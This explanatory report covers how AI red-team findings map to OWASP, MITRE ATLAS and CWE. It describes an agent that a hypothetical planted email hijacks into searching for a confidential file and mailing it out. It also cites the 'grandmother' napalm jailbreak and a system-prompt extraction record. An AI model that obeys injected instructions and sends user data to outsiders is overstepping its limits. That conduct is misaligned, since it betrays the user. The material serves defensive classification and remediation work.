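# Mapping AI red-team findings to security frameworks and system-level fixes

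## How a model failure becomes a security finding

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find its flaws before someone hostile does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, and few people in AI knew of it before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen undesirable behaviour. When the system contains a language model, the attack is usually text, and the failure is a reply or action that the owner wanted to prevent.

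A red team's record of a model failure counts as a finding when someone else can use it to repeat the failure, so it has to contain the input, the system's response and the test conditions. A security engineer also needs information that mostly comes from outside the model, including who gained access to what, which check was missing, how much damage could follow, and what software change would prevent it.

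### The parts of an application

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A developer builds an application around it, and the application's ordinary software decides what text the model receives and what happens to its output. The input is called the context. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on what the application is for, how it should answer and what it should refuse. The user's message follows. Many applications add retrieved content, such as emails, web pages or passages from company documents that the software selected as relevant to the request.

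Tools are functions that let the model take actions, such as sending an email. The developer gives the model a list of them with descriptions. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to use one of these functions, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An application that repeats this loop over several steps is an agent. Only the software has direct access to the mail server or the file store. It holds credentials, typically a token that the user granted when signing in, and the server treats every request with that token as the user's own.

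These inputs should differ in authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents as a ranking. The model-maker's hard rules rank highest, followed by the developer's prompt with high authority and the user's message with medium authority. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool outputs have none. The ranking is not a standard, and vendors differ on details. Models also may not follow it, because they receive all the text in one stream and have no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

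How much a model failure matters depends on which capabilities the application combines. In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Willison (2025) warns that an application is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Developers can avoid this combination by removing one of the three. For instance, OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas has a "logged out mode", which Willison calls very smart, in which the agent acts on websites without the user's credentials.

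### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The term dates from 13 May 2022, when, according to Willison, a user named @himbodhisattva asked whether "the equivalent of sql injection" would work on services built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form, the software pastes it into its own command without checking it, and the database executes the combined command. Prompt injection works the same way, except that the pasted text is ordinary language and a model acts on it.

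Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data that the application has fetched. The attacker adds a text x. The injection is direct if the attacker enters x as part of u, and indirect if the attacker plants x in an email or web page that the application later fetches into d. In both cases the attacker wants the x most likely to succeed, where a yes-or-no test decides whether the response met the attacker's objective. Success is a matter of probability because a model's output is partly random, so the same x can work on one run and fail on the next. The victims also differ, and NIST points out that the person harmed in an indirect attack is often the user.

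An indirect injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that searched the documentation of a software project he maintains. When somebody asked it for the meaning of life, the closest match its search found was a passage in the release notes containing the example prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil". The model followed that instruction in its answer.

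A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content or behaviour that its safety rules forbid. In a well-known example, the user asks the model to speak as a grandmother who used to read out napalm recipes.

People understandably confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Developers often write safety rules into the system prompt, so a user who overrides the prompt injects instructions and breaks the safety rules at the same time, as Willison noted in March 2024. Published definitions also disagree. Willison (2024) complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack", a category that also includes direct injection, but it lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes the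 two by objective, saying that injection hijacks the application's task while a jailbreak gets the application to produce content that violates policy. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that the person jailbreaking is typically the user.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking then frees the model from its constraints, including those that exist only in the system prompt. Under this scheme, an email that gets an assistant to break a rule against sending files to strangers contains a jailbreak, while under most other schemes it is only an injection.

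The account by Damianakis and Psounis is probably the most useful for security work because it classifies attacks by whether there was a trusted instruction for the attacker's text to override, which a tester can check. Neither injection nor jailbreaking is a subset of the other. Making a translation tool write program code is an injection that breaks no safety rule, while the grandmother story, sent to a model with no system prompt, is a jailbreak that overrides no one's instructions.

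Willison warns that this confusion may lead a company to buy a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a product can block the napalm story but still allow an instruction to search the mailbox for sales figures and forward them to a stranger, since nothing in that instruction is offensive or odd. He also considers prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking because it targets applications with access to data and tools. He made that judgment in March 2024, partly because he thought a jailbroken model would give criminals little information they couldn't find elsewhere. That assumption needs to be checked again for more capable models.

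### Two invented findings

The following two findings are hypothetical. Both concern the same imaginary office assistant, which reads a user's mail and can call two tools, `search_files` and `send_email`, with that user's permissions.

In Finding A, an email from outside the company contains instructions telling the assistant to find a certain confidential file and send it to an outside address. The user, unaware of this, asks for a summary of the new mail. The software puts the email into the context, and the model calls `search_files`. The software runs the search with the user's rights and returns the file. The model then calls `send_email`, and the mail server accepts the message because the user is allowed to send mail. The red team runs the test 50 times, and the file leaves the company in 12 of those runs.

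In finding B, the user of the same assistant types a jailbreak, and the assistant writes text that its safety rules forbid. It makes no tool call, and its context contains no private data.

The figure in finding A is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated test that reach the attacker's goal. Here it is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, caution that a rate measured in one session may not be repeated in another, and they recommend a series of runs. At a true rate of 24%, a tester who tried the email once would miss the flaw about three times out of four, and five tries would all fail about a quarter of the time. Even with 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 14% to 37%.

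At a success rate of 24%, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 94% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.76^10), if the attempts are independent. The red team also tried only one text, and an attacker is free to look for a better one. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate means little unless the test inputs suit the application, so comparing two different products on this number alone can mislead.

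### What makes a failure a security matter

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it. Integrity means that data and actions are what authorised people intended. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Finding A damages confidentiality and integrity but not availability. It damages confidentiality because the file reached a stranger, and integrity because the assistant sent a message in the user's name that the user never requested.

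Finding B is harder to classify. The user was authorized to use the assistant, and no one else's data or actions were involved. NIST puts such cases under a fourth heading, "misuse enablement", which covers attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on what a system may produce. The resulting text can cause harm, sometimes serious, but the harm comes from its content rather than from anyone gaining rights over the system.

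A trust boundary is a line in a system where software must check the data or requests that cross it, because the two sides have different rights. An email from a stranger crosses one when it enters the assistant's context, and a request to send a company file crosses another when it leaves for an outside address. In finding A, the system didn't check at either boundary whether the user wanted to send the file.

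The assistant in finding A is also what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that has its own rights and is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. The standard example is a compiler that is allowed to write to a billing file. A user who isn't allowed to write to that file names it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. In finding A, the attacker cannot open the user's files but can misuse the assistant's access to them by writing to the user. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* applies the term to prompt injection in general, on the grounds that the model settles conflicts between instructions by learned heuristics instead of hard constraints. The term fits best where the attacker gains the use of rights they lack, and hardly fits where an injected sentence only makes a translation app talk like a pirate.

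Some further words sound interchangeable and are not. The definitions of risk and control here follow Srivastava and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | In finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of flaw, which many products may share | Software carries out a model's tool calls without checking whether the user wanted them |
| Vulnerability | One flaw in one product | That gap in this assistant, in the version under test |
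| Technique | A thing an attacker does | Indirect prompt injection by email |
| Incident | An event in which somebody suffers the harm or the breach | None so far, since only the red team has sent the email |
| Risk | The likelihood that a threat exploits the vulnerability, together with the severity of the result | Depends on who can write to the user and what the files contain |
| Control | A measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact | A rule in the mail software that blocks company files from going to unknown addresses |

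Public catalogues follow the same divisions. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists weaknesses, the CVE Program lists vulnerabilities, and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists techniques. A red team that reports only "prompt injection" has named a technique but has not yet identified what is wrong with the product.

### From failure to retest

The work runs through six steps: reproduce the failure, find the boundary it crossed, classify it, judge the impact, fix it and test again.

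To reproduce finding A, a second tester needs the exact email, the model version, the system prompt, the list of tools and their permissions, and enough trials to see a failure that occurs a quarter of the time. Looking for the security boundary then means examining the software's actions rather than the model's words. The assistant cannot refuse all mail from strangers, since reading mail is its job, so the more promising boundary is the one between the assistant and the outside address. The same search finds no crossed boundary in finding B, because the user got past a content rule but nobody gained a permission they lacked.

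Classifying the failure gives it a name that other organisations recognise, and assessing its impact shows how urgent it is. Both steps depend on the boundary. Without it, the two findings look like the same case of a model following instructions in cleverly written text.

A model-level fix changes the model or its prompt, or puts a classifier around it, so that it resists the attack more often. A system-level fix is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds even when an attack on the model succeeds. One such limit is tool authorisation, which checks whether a specific tool call, with its arguments, is allowed at that moment. Another is least privilege, which gives a component only the rights its current task needs, so an assistant that is summarising mail would have no right to send it. Both kinds of fix can address Finding A. Finding B has to be fixed mainly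 in the model and the filters around it, because the failure is the forbidden text itself, and access rules can do little about that.

The retest repeats the original attack and variations on it. It also runs the assistant's ordinary tasks, because a rule that blocks every outgoing attachment would prevent finding A but also disrupt much of the office's work. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which an organisation tracks issues, ranks them by risk, applies mitigations and verifies that the fixes create no new problems. Without this loop, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Their loop has no separate step for locating the boundary, although the rest of their argument seems to support adding one.

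Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and neglects the systems that contain those models and the people who use them. They want testers to probe the model at the micro level and examine the whole system at the macro level, from inception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Macro-level testing begins by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Findings at each level should inform testing at the other, so that a flaw in the model prompts a reassessment of the system's risks.

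If the red team had tested only the model in Finding A, it would have reported that the model obeyed planted instructions in 24% of trials, and it would probably have recommended more training. It would not have asked why an assistant that was summarising mail could send files to strangers.

Majumdar and colleagues base their criticism on the literature and on experience in cybersecurity. They do not count how many red-team exercises stop at the model, so it is unclear how common the fault is. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not fully carry over to probabilistic systems, and that tools for tracing a flaw across a system's components have yet to be built.

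Several kinds of evidence cover the six steps. Standards documents and vendor policies determine what a failure is called and who will accept it as a vulnerability. Case reports follow individual flaws through to their patches, while vulnerability counts cover many flaws in little detail and include only those that somebody reported. Scoring studies provide evidence on how impact is judged. The evidence on fixes comes from theoretical results, controlled experiments and observations of systems in daily use.

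## What OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and CWE classify, and how a finding is mapped

Security teams take most of their names for red-team findings from three public catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains a ranked list of risks. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, which lists attack techniques, and CWE, which lists weaknesses. One failure can have an entry in all three, each covering a different part of what went wrong.

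These catalogues record what groups of specialists have agreed on. How strong they are as evidence depends on who took part, how the participants decided on the wording and what they checked it against.

### The OWASP lists

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the ten risks its contributors consider most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs). The third edition came out in August 2026. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts produced it and tested their judgment against thousands of real incidents. Invicti, a company that sells security-testing software, says the ranking is based mainly on a community vote, with the incident data as a new check. SC Media, a security news outlet, published the full ranking in an article it produced with OWASP.

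| ID | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | Direct and indirect injection, now including attacks that cross media or persist in memory |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching people who have no right to it |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain | Flawed or malicious models, training data and add-ons from third parties |
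| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering that skews what a model produces |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that exhaust the service or run up its costs |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | False output that people or other systems act on |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions and policies not meant for users |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index from which an application retrieves text |
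| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | Software that passes on a model's output without checking it |

The ten entries include attacks (prompt injection), harms (sensitive information disclosure) and design faults (excessive agency). Since an attack can exploit a design fault and cause a harm, a failure in an agent usually belongs under several entries. A team that has to pick only one will lose information.

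According to SC Media, OWASP's advice to developers on hidden context is to assume that outsiders can discover the system prompt, to keep passwords and tokens out of it, and never to make it the only control on authorisation. A line in the prompt of the office assistant from finding A, such as "never send files to strangers", would fail that last requirement if nothing else enforced the rule.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative writes a second list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in the finance open-source foundation's AI governance framework, lists others, including Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07). The agentic list divides what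 an agent does after a successful injection into several categories, while the LLM list puts most of it under excessive agency.

A high rank on either list is a judgment about applications in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although relatively few incidents were recorded. A company therefore can't use the rank to determine how urgent its own finding is. An LLM10 flaw in a payment system may well matter more than an LLM01 flaw in a chatbot that recommends films.

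### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in version 2026.07 of its data file, lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims. Fourteen of them, including Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration and Impact, refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker gets to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target. Network defenders therefore already know most of the aims, and most of what is new is in the techniques.

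The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. EC-Council, a security training company, lists 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations for August 2026. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, the combined total has risen by about half in under a year.

Much of ATLAS's growth comes from industry. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for contributing to a project that began in 2024. The project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Outsiders can also propose entries through the website, and MITRE now publishes a release every month. MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for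 AI agents, on a first set of 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in an agent's long-term memory or in a conversation thread to affect its later behaviour.

Unlike a ranked list, ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if researchers have shown it works in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system in a red-team exercise or demonstration, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Finding A on its own would support "demonstrated" if the test system was realistic. The grades don't measure how often a technique is used, since one incident is enough for "realized".

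### CWE and the weakness behind prompt injection

CWE, now 20 years old, is the oldest and broadest of the catalogues. Version 5.0 of October 2026 lists 956 weaknesses, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). Most have nothing to do with AI. Specialists from companies, universities and government agencies propose entries, and working groups revise them over several rounds.

CWE's entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from external data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from developer directives. CWE lists it as a child of CWE-77, command injection. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CWE's AI working group commented on many parts of it.

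That parentage explains the word "neutralization", but prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. A developer can send a SQL database the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. CWE advises developers to validate input against well-known software attacks and to strip out markup that has a special meaning to the model. The email in finding A, written in plain English, would pass both checks.

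CWE's guidance on using the entry allows for this. Under that guidance, users should check that the flaw lies in how the product builds its prompts, and should be aware that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root weakness. Two vulnerability records from 2026 illustrate the difference. In REMS, a monitoring product, a logged-in user could type a message that made the chat assistant reveal its hidden system prompt, and the record cites only CWE-1427. In DeepSeek-Reasonix, the flaw was in the `discoverDocs` function, and the published exploit's title describes prompt injection through an AGENTS.md file, leading to command execution. That record cites both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Citing CWE-349 is useful because it identifies the decision to trust the file as part of the fault.

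Entries for prompt injection in all three catalogues are weaker evidence than three separate investigations that each identified it, because the same people and companies are active in more than one catalogue. Zenity helped to write ATLAS's agent techniques, and its co-founder publicly backs the OWASP list. Palo Alto Networks contributed to that list and sells products against the risks on it. OWASP also maps its entries to ATLAS and CWE, so its writers clearly read both. These connections aren't a reason to distrust the catalogues, since the people who know these attacks best often work for such companies.

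### Mapping finding A

A tester can map a finding by answering five questions, in this order:

1. **Entry point.** How did the attacker's text get into the context?
2. **Model behaviour.** What did the model do that its operator or user did not intend?
3. **Boundary crossed.** Where did data or a request pass between parts of the system with different rights?
4. **Harm.** Who lost what?
5. **Missing control.** Which check in ordinary software would have stopped it?

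The tester then looks for an entry that fits each step of the attack. MITRE (2026) used a similar method to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. MITRE's team matched each attack pattern to ATLAS entries, drew the sequence as a flow, and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on and defenders might therefore block.

In finding A, the text arrived in a stranger's email, so the technique is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS) and the risk is LLM01:2026. The model then switched from the user's task of summarising the mail to the attacker's task, which fits ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.

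The assistant's first tool call was `search_files`. Two MITRE ATLAS techniques describe this step. *AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0053) covers attackers who use their access to an agent to invoke its tools. *Data from AI Services* (AML.T0085) is more specific and covers collecting an organisation's sensitive information through its AI services. At this point, no outsider had the file. It had moved from the user's file store into the context of the user's own assistant, and the user was allowed to read it.

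The harm occurred when `send_email` was called. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) covers attackers who extract data by putting it into the inputs of a tool that can write or send, and lists email as an example. The definition includes legitimate tools that an attacker invokes through prompt injection, so the match is close. The file left the company for an outside address, so the harm belongs under LLM02:2026.

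The missing control was a check on whether the user wanted this message sent. In OWASP's terms, this is excessive agency (LLM03:2026), because summarising mail doesn't require permission to send it. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database that republishes ATLAS data, rates AML.T0086 as "realized" and links it to the mitigation AML.M0028, which covers agent tool permissions.

| Step | OWASP | ATLAS | CWE |
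|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email enters the context | LLM01:2026 | AML.T0051.001 | CWE-1427, provisional |
| The model takes on the email's task | ASI01 | | |
| The model calls `search_files` and gets the file | ASI02 | AML.T0053, AML.T0085 | |
| The model calls `send_email` and the file leaves | LLM02:2026, ASI02 | AML.T0086 | |
| No software checks whether the user wanted this | LLM03:2026 | AML.M0028 (mitigation) | CWE-441, provisional |

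The CWE column is the least certain. CWE-1427 applies on a plain reading because the assistant builds its prompt from outside data, but CWE's own guidance casts doubt on it as the root cause of an indirect injection. CWE-441 is the obvious candidate from its title, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", and its alternative name, "Confused Deputy", but a tester should compare the entry's current text with the finding before citing it. The choice affects the repair, because a developer who reads only CWE-1427 will probably work on how the software assembles the prompt, while one who reads CWE-441 will look at whose authority the assistant uses to send mail.

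The table has no column for the boundary because none of the catalogues records it. Their entries describe general types, and a boundary belongs to a particular product. The red team has to describe it in a separate sentence, such as "the mail server accepts any message sent with the user's token, including messages the user never asked for". An engineer would probably find that sentence more useful than any of the identifiers.

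Each entry in the mapping also needs evidence from the test log. AML.T0085 belongs only if the log shows that the search returned the file, and AML.T0086 only if it shows that the message left the company. In 38 of the 50 runs, the file stayed inside the company. The model may have ignored the email in some of those runs, and found the file but stopped in others. A log of tool calls can distinguish these cases, and the red team could then report a success rate for each step as well as the overall 24%. If the model searched for the file in 40 runs and sent it in 12, the injection itself worked in 80% of runs, far more than the overall rate.

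ASI06 doesn't apply to finding A because nothing in the finding stays in the assistant's memory for a later session. AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak, would fit only under the broad scheme of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, since nothing in the record shows that the model broke a safety rule.

The table also suggests putting the fix at the `send_email` call. An attacker who can't use email might plant the same instructions in a calendar invitation or a shared document, which would change the first row but not the fourth. Of the assistant's two tools, only `send_email` reaches the outside world. Unless the assistant has another way out, such as loading an image from an address that the attacker controls, every version of this theft has to go through that call. A report labeled only "LLM01: prompt injection" would have directed attention to the first row.

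Mapping A this way produces about ten tags for one vulnerability. A company that measures its security by counting tags would count that vulnerability about ten times, and its product would look worse if the red team mapped findings thoroughly than if it mapped them carelessly. Counting findings instead of tags avoids both problems.

### Mapping finding B

In finding B, the jailbreak, the entry point was the user's own message, the unintended behaviour was producing the forbidden text, and the attack crossed no boundary. The harm comes under NIST's misuse enablement heading, and the missing control is a model refusal or an output filter.

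The ATLAS technique is AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak. The usual OWASP choice is LLM01:2026, though it fits less well than it does for finding A. By Damianakis and Psounis's test, the attack is an injection only if it overrode a trusted instruction, such as a rule in the system prompt. CWE-1427 is doubtful too, because CWE's guidance suggests that another weakness may be the root cause in some cases, including jailbreaking. Leaving the CWE field empty seems more honest than filling it with the nearest match.

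Findings A and B now share the label LLM01:2026, although a confidential file left the company only in A. Finding B would also map to the same entries whether the forbidden text was a crude joke or working ransomware, because those entries all describe how the user got the text. To convey the harm, the red team has to describe the content, say who could misuse it, and consider how easily that person could have got it elsewhere.

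### Identifiers that change meaning

OWASP numbers its LLM entries by rank, so an entry's number can change between editions. Excessive agency was LLM06 in 2025 and is LLM03 in 2026, which Invicti calls the biggest climb on the list. Supply chain risks were LLM03 in 2025 and are now LLM04. LLM06 is now unbounded consumption, which used to be LLM10.

A red-team report that cites "LLM06" without a year could therefore refer to an agent with too many rights or a service that somebody can flood with expensive requests. A dashboard that adds up LLM03 findings from 2025 and 2026 would count tampered models together with agents that have too many rights, and the error would be hard to spot in the total. Entry names can also change between editions. The 2025 list had an entry for system prompt leakage, and the nearest 2026 entry is hidden context exposure, which also covers tool descriptions and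 policy information.

ATLAS and CWE have a milder form of the problem, because their identifiers don't depend on rank. AML.T0053 is called "Exploit LLM Plugin/Tool" in a paper from May 2026 and "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in MITRE's definition, so its name has changed but its number hasn't. CWE's editors have changed CWE-1427 in four releases since September 2025, but the recorded changes are only to its references, examples, relationships and similar details. But ATLAS is released monthly, so a technique missing from last spring's mapping may not have existed when the mapping was written. A careful mapping gives the year or version of each catalogue and includes each entry's name with its number.

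### Crosswalks between frameworks

Companies usually work with more than one framework. Auditors may hold them to an ISO standard, regulators to the EU AI Act, and customers to guidance from NIST. A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another, so a team can classify a finding once and look up the matching entries in other frameworks.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026) links 51 entries from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier edition, *GenAI Security Crosswalk* version 2.0.0, covered three source lists and 17 frameworks. The Top 10 document includes its own mappings to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, by SC Media's count.

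For finding A, a security officer would start from LLM03:2026 and find the controls that the crosswalk links to excessive agency. She could then check whether the company already claims to have them. This helps her spot gaps and puts the finding into terms that an auditor will recognise.

The link only shows that a control is relevant to a type of risk. Suppose the crosswalk leads to a requirement that staff have only the access their jobs need, and the company passed an audit on it last year in which the auditors looked at employees' accounts. The assistant acts with an employee's token, so it formally meets the requirement, but it can still send any of that employee's files to anyone. Somebody has to test whether the control covers the assistant's tool calls.

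*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. It uses directed content analysis, in which researchers sort material into categories from an existing scheme. The study found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

Some OWASP categories have few cases in ATLAS. Attackers may seldom exploit those risks, or the small number may result from how MITRE collects cases. ATLAS documents what adversaries do, and a risk such as misinformation can cause harm without an adversary.

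Other gaps concern vulnerabilities specific to one modality (one kind of input or output, such as images or speech). A team that tests only with text could finish mapping its findings to the OWASP list and still miss these vulnerabilities.

The remaining gap is that OWASP's list doesn't cover how attackers prepare before they touch the target, while ATLAS has techniques for this. For example, the attacker in finding A might have learned from the company's technical blog that its assistant can search files and send mail, which ATLAS classifies as AML.T0000.002. The omission makes sense on a list for developers, who can't stop attackers from reading public material, but a team that wants to detect attacks early would need the ATLAS entry.

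The comparison covers only documented attacks, because the 52 cases are ones that people submitted to MITRE or that MITRE chose to write up. A study of this design cannot reveal a kind of attack that both frameworks miss. Its result supports using the two together, with ATLAS for the sequence of the attack and OWASP for the risks in the product.

### Automatic tags

Red-teaming software now does some of this classification by itself. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform from the security company Dreadnode. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent picks the attacks, runs them and writes up the findings. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. The platform uses that score and the goal's category to set each finding's severity, then tags the finding with entries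 from the OWASP lists, ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Google's Secure AI Framework.

The platform derives its tags from the goal category and the type of attack, which both describe what the tester tried to do. The five questions above start instead from what happened in the system.

In the paper's case study, the agent made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, covering 68 goals. The results included ransomware, self-harm instructions, a phishing email, a robocall script that sent voters to the wrong polling place, and a job advertisement in gendered language. The paper's summary of the tags has only five rows: LLM01:2025, AML.T0051.000 for direct injection, AML.T0054 for jailbreaks, one NIST measure, and Google's category for manipulated input. All five describe the method, so a reader couldn't use them to tell the ransomware from the job advertisement.

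A prompt injection tag in the platform's output doesn't establish that an injection worked, because the platform tags every finding, including those from attacks that the model refused. Dheekonda and colleagues report 573 findings, but only 421 attacks that succeeded fully (401) or partly (20). At least 152 findings must therefore come from the 253 attacks that the model refused. The platform rated exactly 152 findings as low in severity, which suggests that these are the same ones.

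Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can misclassify findings and overestimate their severity. Their platform lets a person change a finding's outcome, adjust its severity and record the reasons. That review can correct mistakes about whether the attack succeeded, but it doesn't establish whether the tags describe the right steps. For an attack like finding A, the paper lists ATLAS tags for prompt injection and the use of an agent's tools, but not AML.T0086, which describes the theft itself.

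Automatic tagging is still useful when a test produces hundreds of results, because it names them consistently and lets a team find every result that involved, say, tool misuse. It works best as a first pass, after which someone with access to the logs and the system's design corrects the tags on the findings that matter.

A tag is a claim that a failure belongs to a known type. Once a person has checked it against the log, it is good evidence for that claim, and it leads the reader to other cases and to mitigations that people have used before. It doesn't show whether an outsider could repeat the attack on the deployed product, how much damage would follow, whether the vendor will treat the failure as a vulnerability, or whether a repair worked. If the company stops the office assistant from sending files to unknown addresses, the stranger's email will still be a case of AML.T0051.001, and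 the model may still follow its instructions in some runs.

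## Which failures vendors and the CVE Program accept as vulnerabilities

After classifying a finding, a red team usually reports it to the product's vendor, which decides whether the failure is a vulnerability. If the vendor accepts it as one, it will normally fix the product. It may also pay the finder and publish a CVE record so that other companies can learn of the flaw.

Many vendors publish policies on which reports they accept. A bug bounty programme pays for valid reports, while a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts them without payment and may protect the reporter from legal action. A policy shows what the vendor says it will accept, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen to a particular report, because the vendor's staff still judge each case.

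### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, and left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy on the main bug bounty platforms, through web searches, and in `security.txt` files, where websites publish a contact for security reports. They found 168 policies, some of them little more than an email address. The other 96 vendors (36%) had no channel for reports.

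Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues sorted the relevant passages by type of flaw and noted whether the vendor accepted it. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Type of failure | Accept | Reject | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond what a user is authorised to do | 8 | 0 | 100% |
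| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%, which is also the figure in its conclusion.

The 71% for prompt injection means 10 of the 14 vendors that mention it, and those 10 are only about 4% of the full sample. Because the groups are small, the share would become 57% or 86% if two of those 14 vendors changed position. The broad order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures, since the gap between 9 of 9 and 3 of 11 is large.

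Vendors are most willing to accept a failure they have defined by its result. In Finding A, a stranger's email makes the office assistant send out a confidential file. A red team could report this as "prompt injection" or as "an outsider can obtain a user's confidential files". Both descriptions are true, but four vendors exclude the first category and none excludes the second, so the report should probably begin with the loss of the file.

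Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding a type of failure, and seven said they expected models to behave that way. Four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch such flaws. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and partly because preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible.

Five vendors objected that testers can't reproduce such failures consistently. A vendor could raise the same objection to Finding A, so the red team should ask the vendor's engineer in the report to run about as many trials as the team did.

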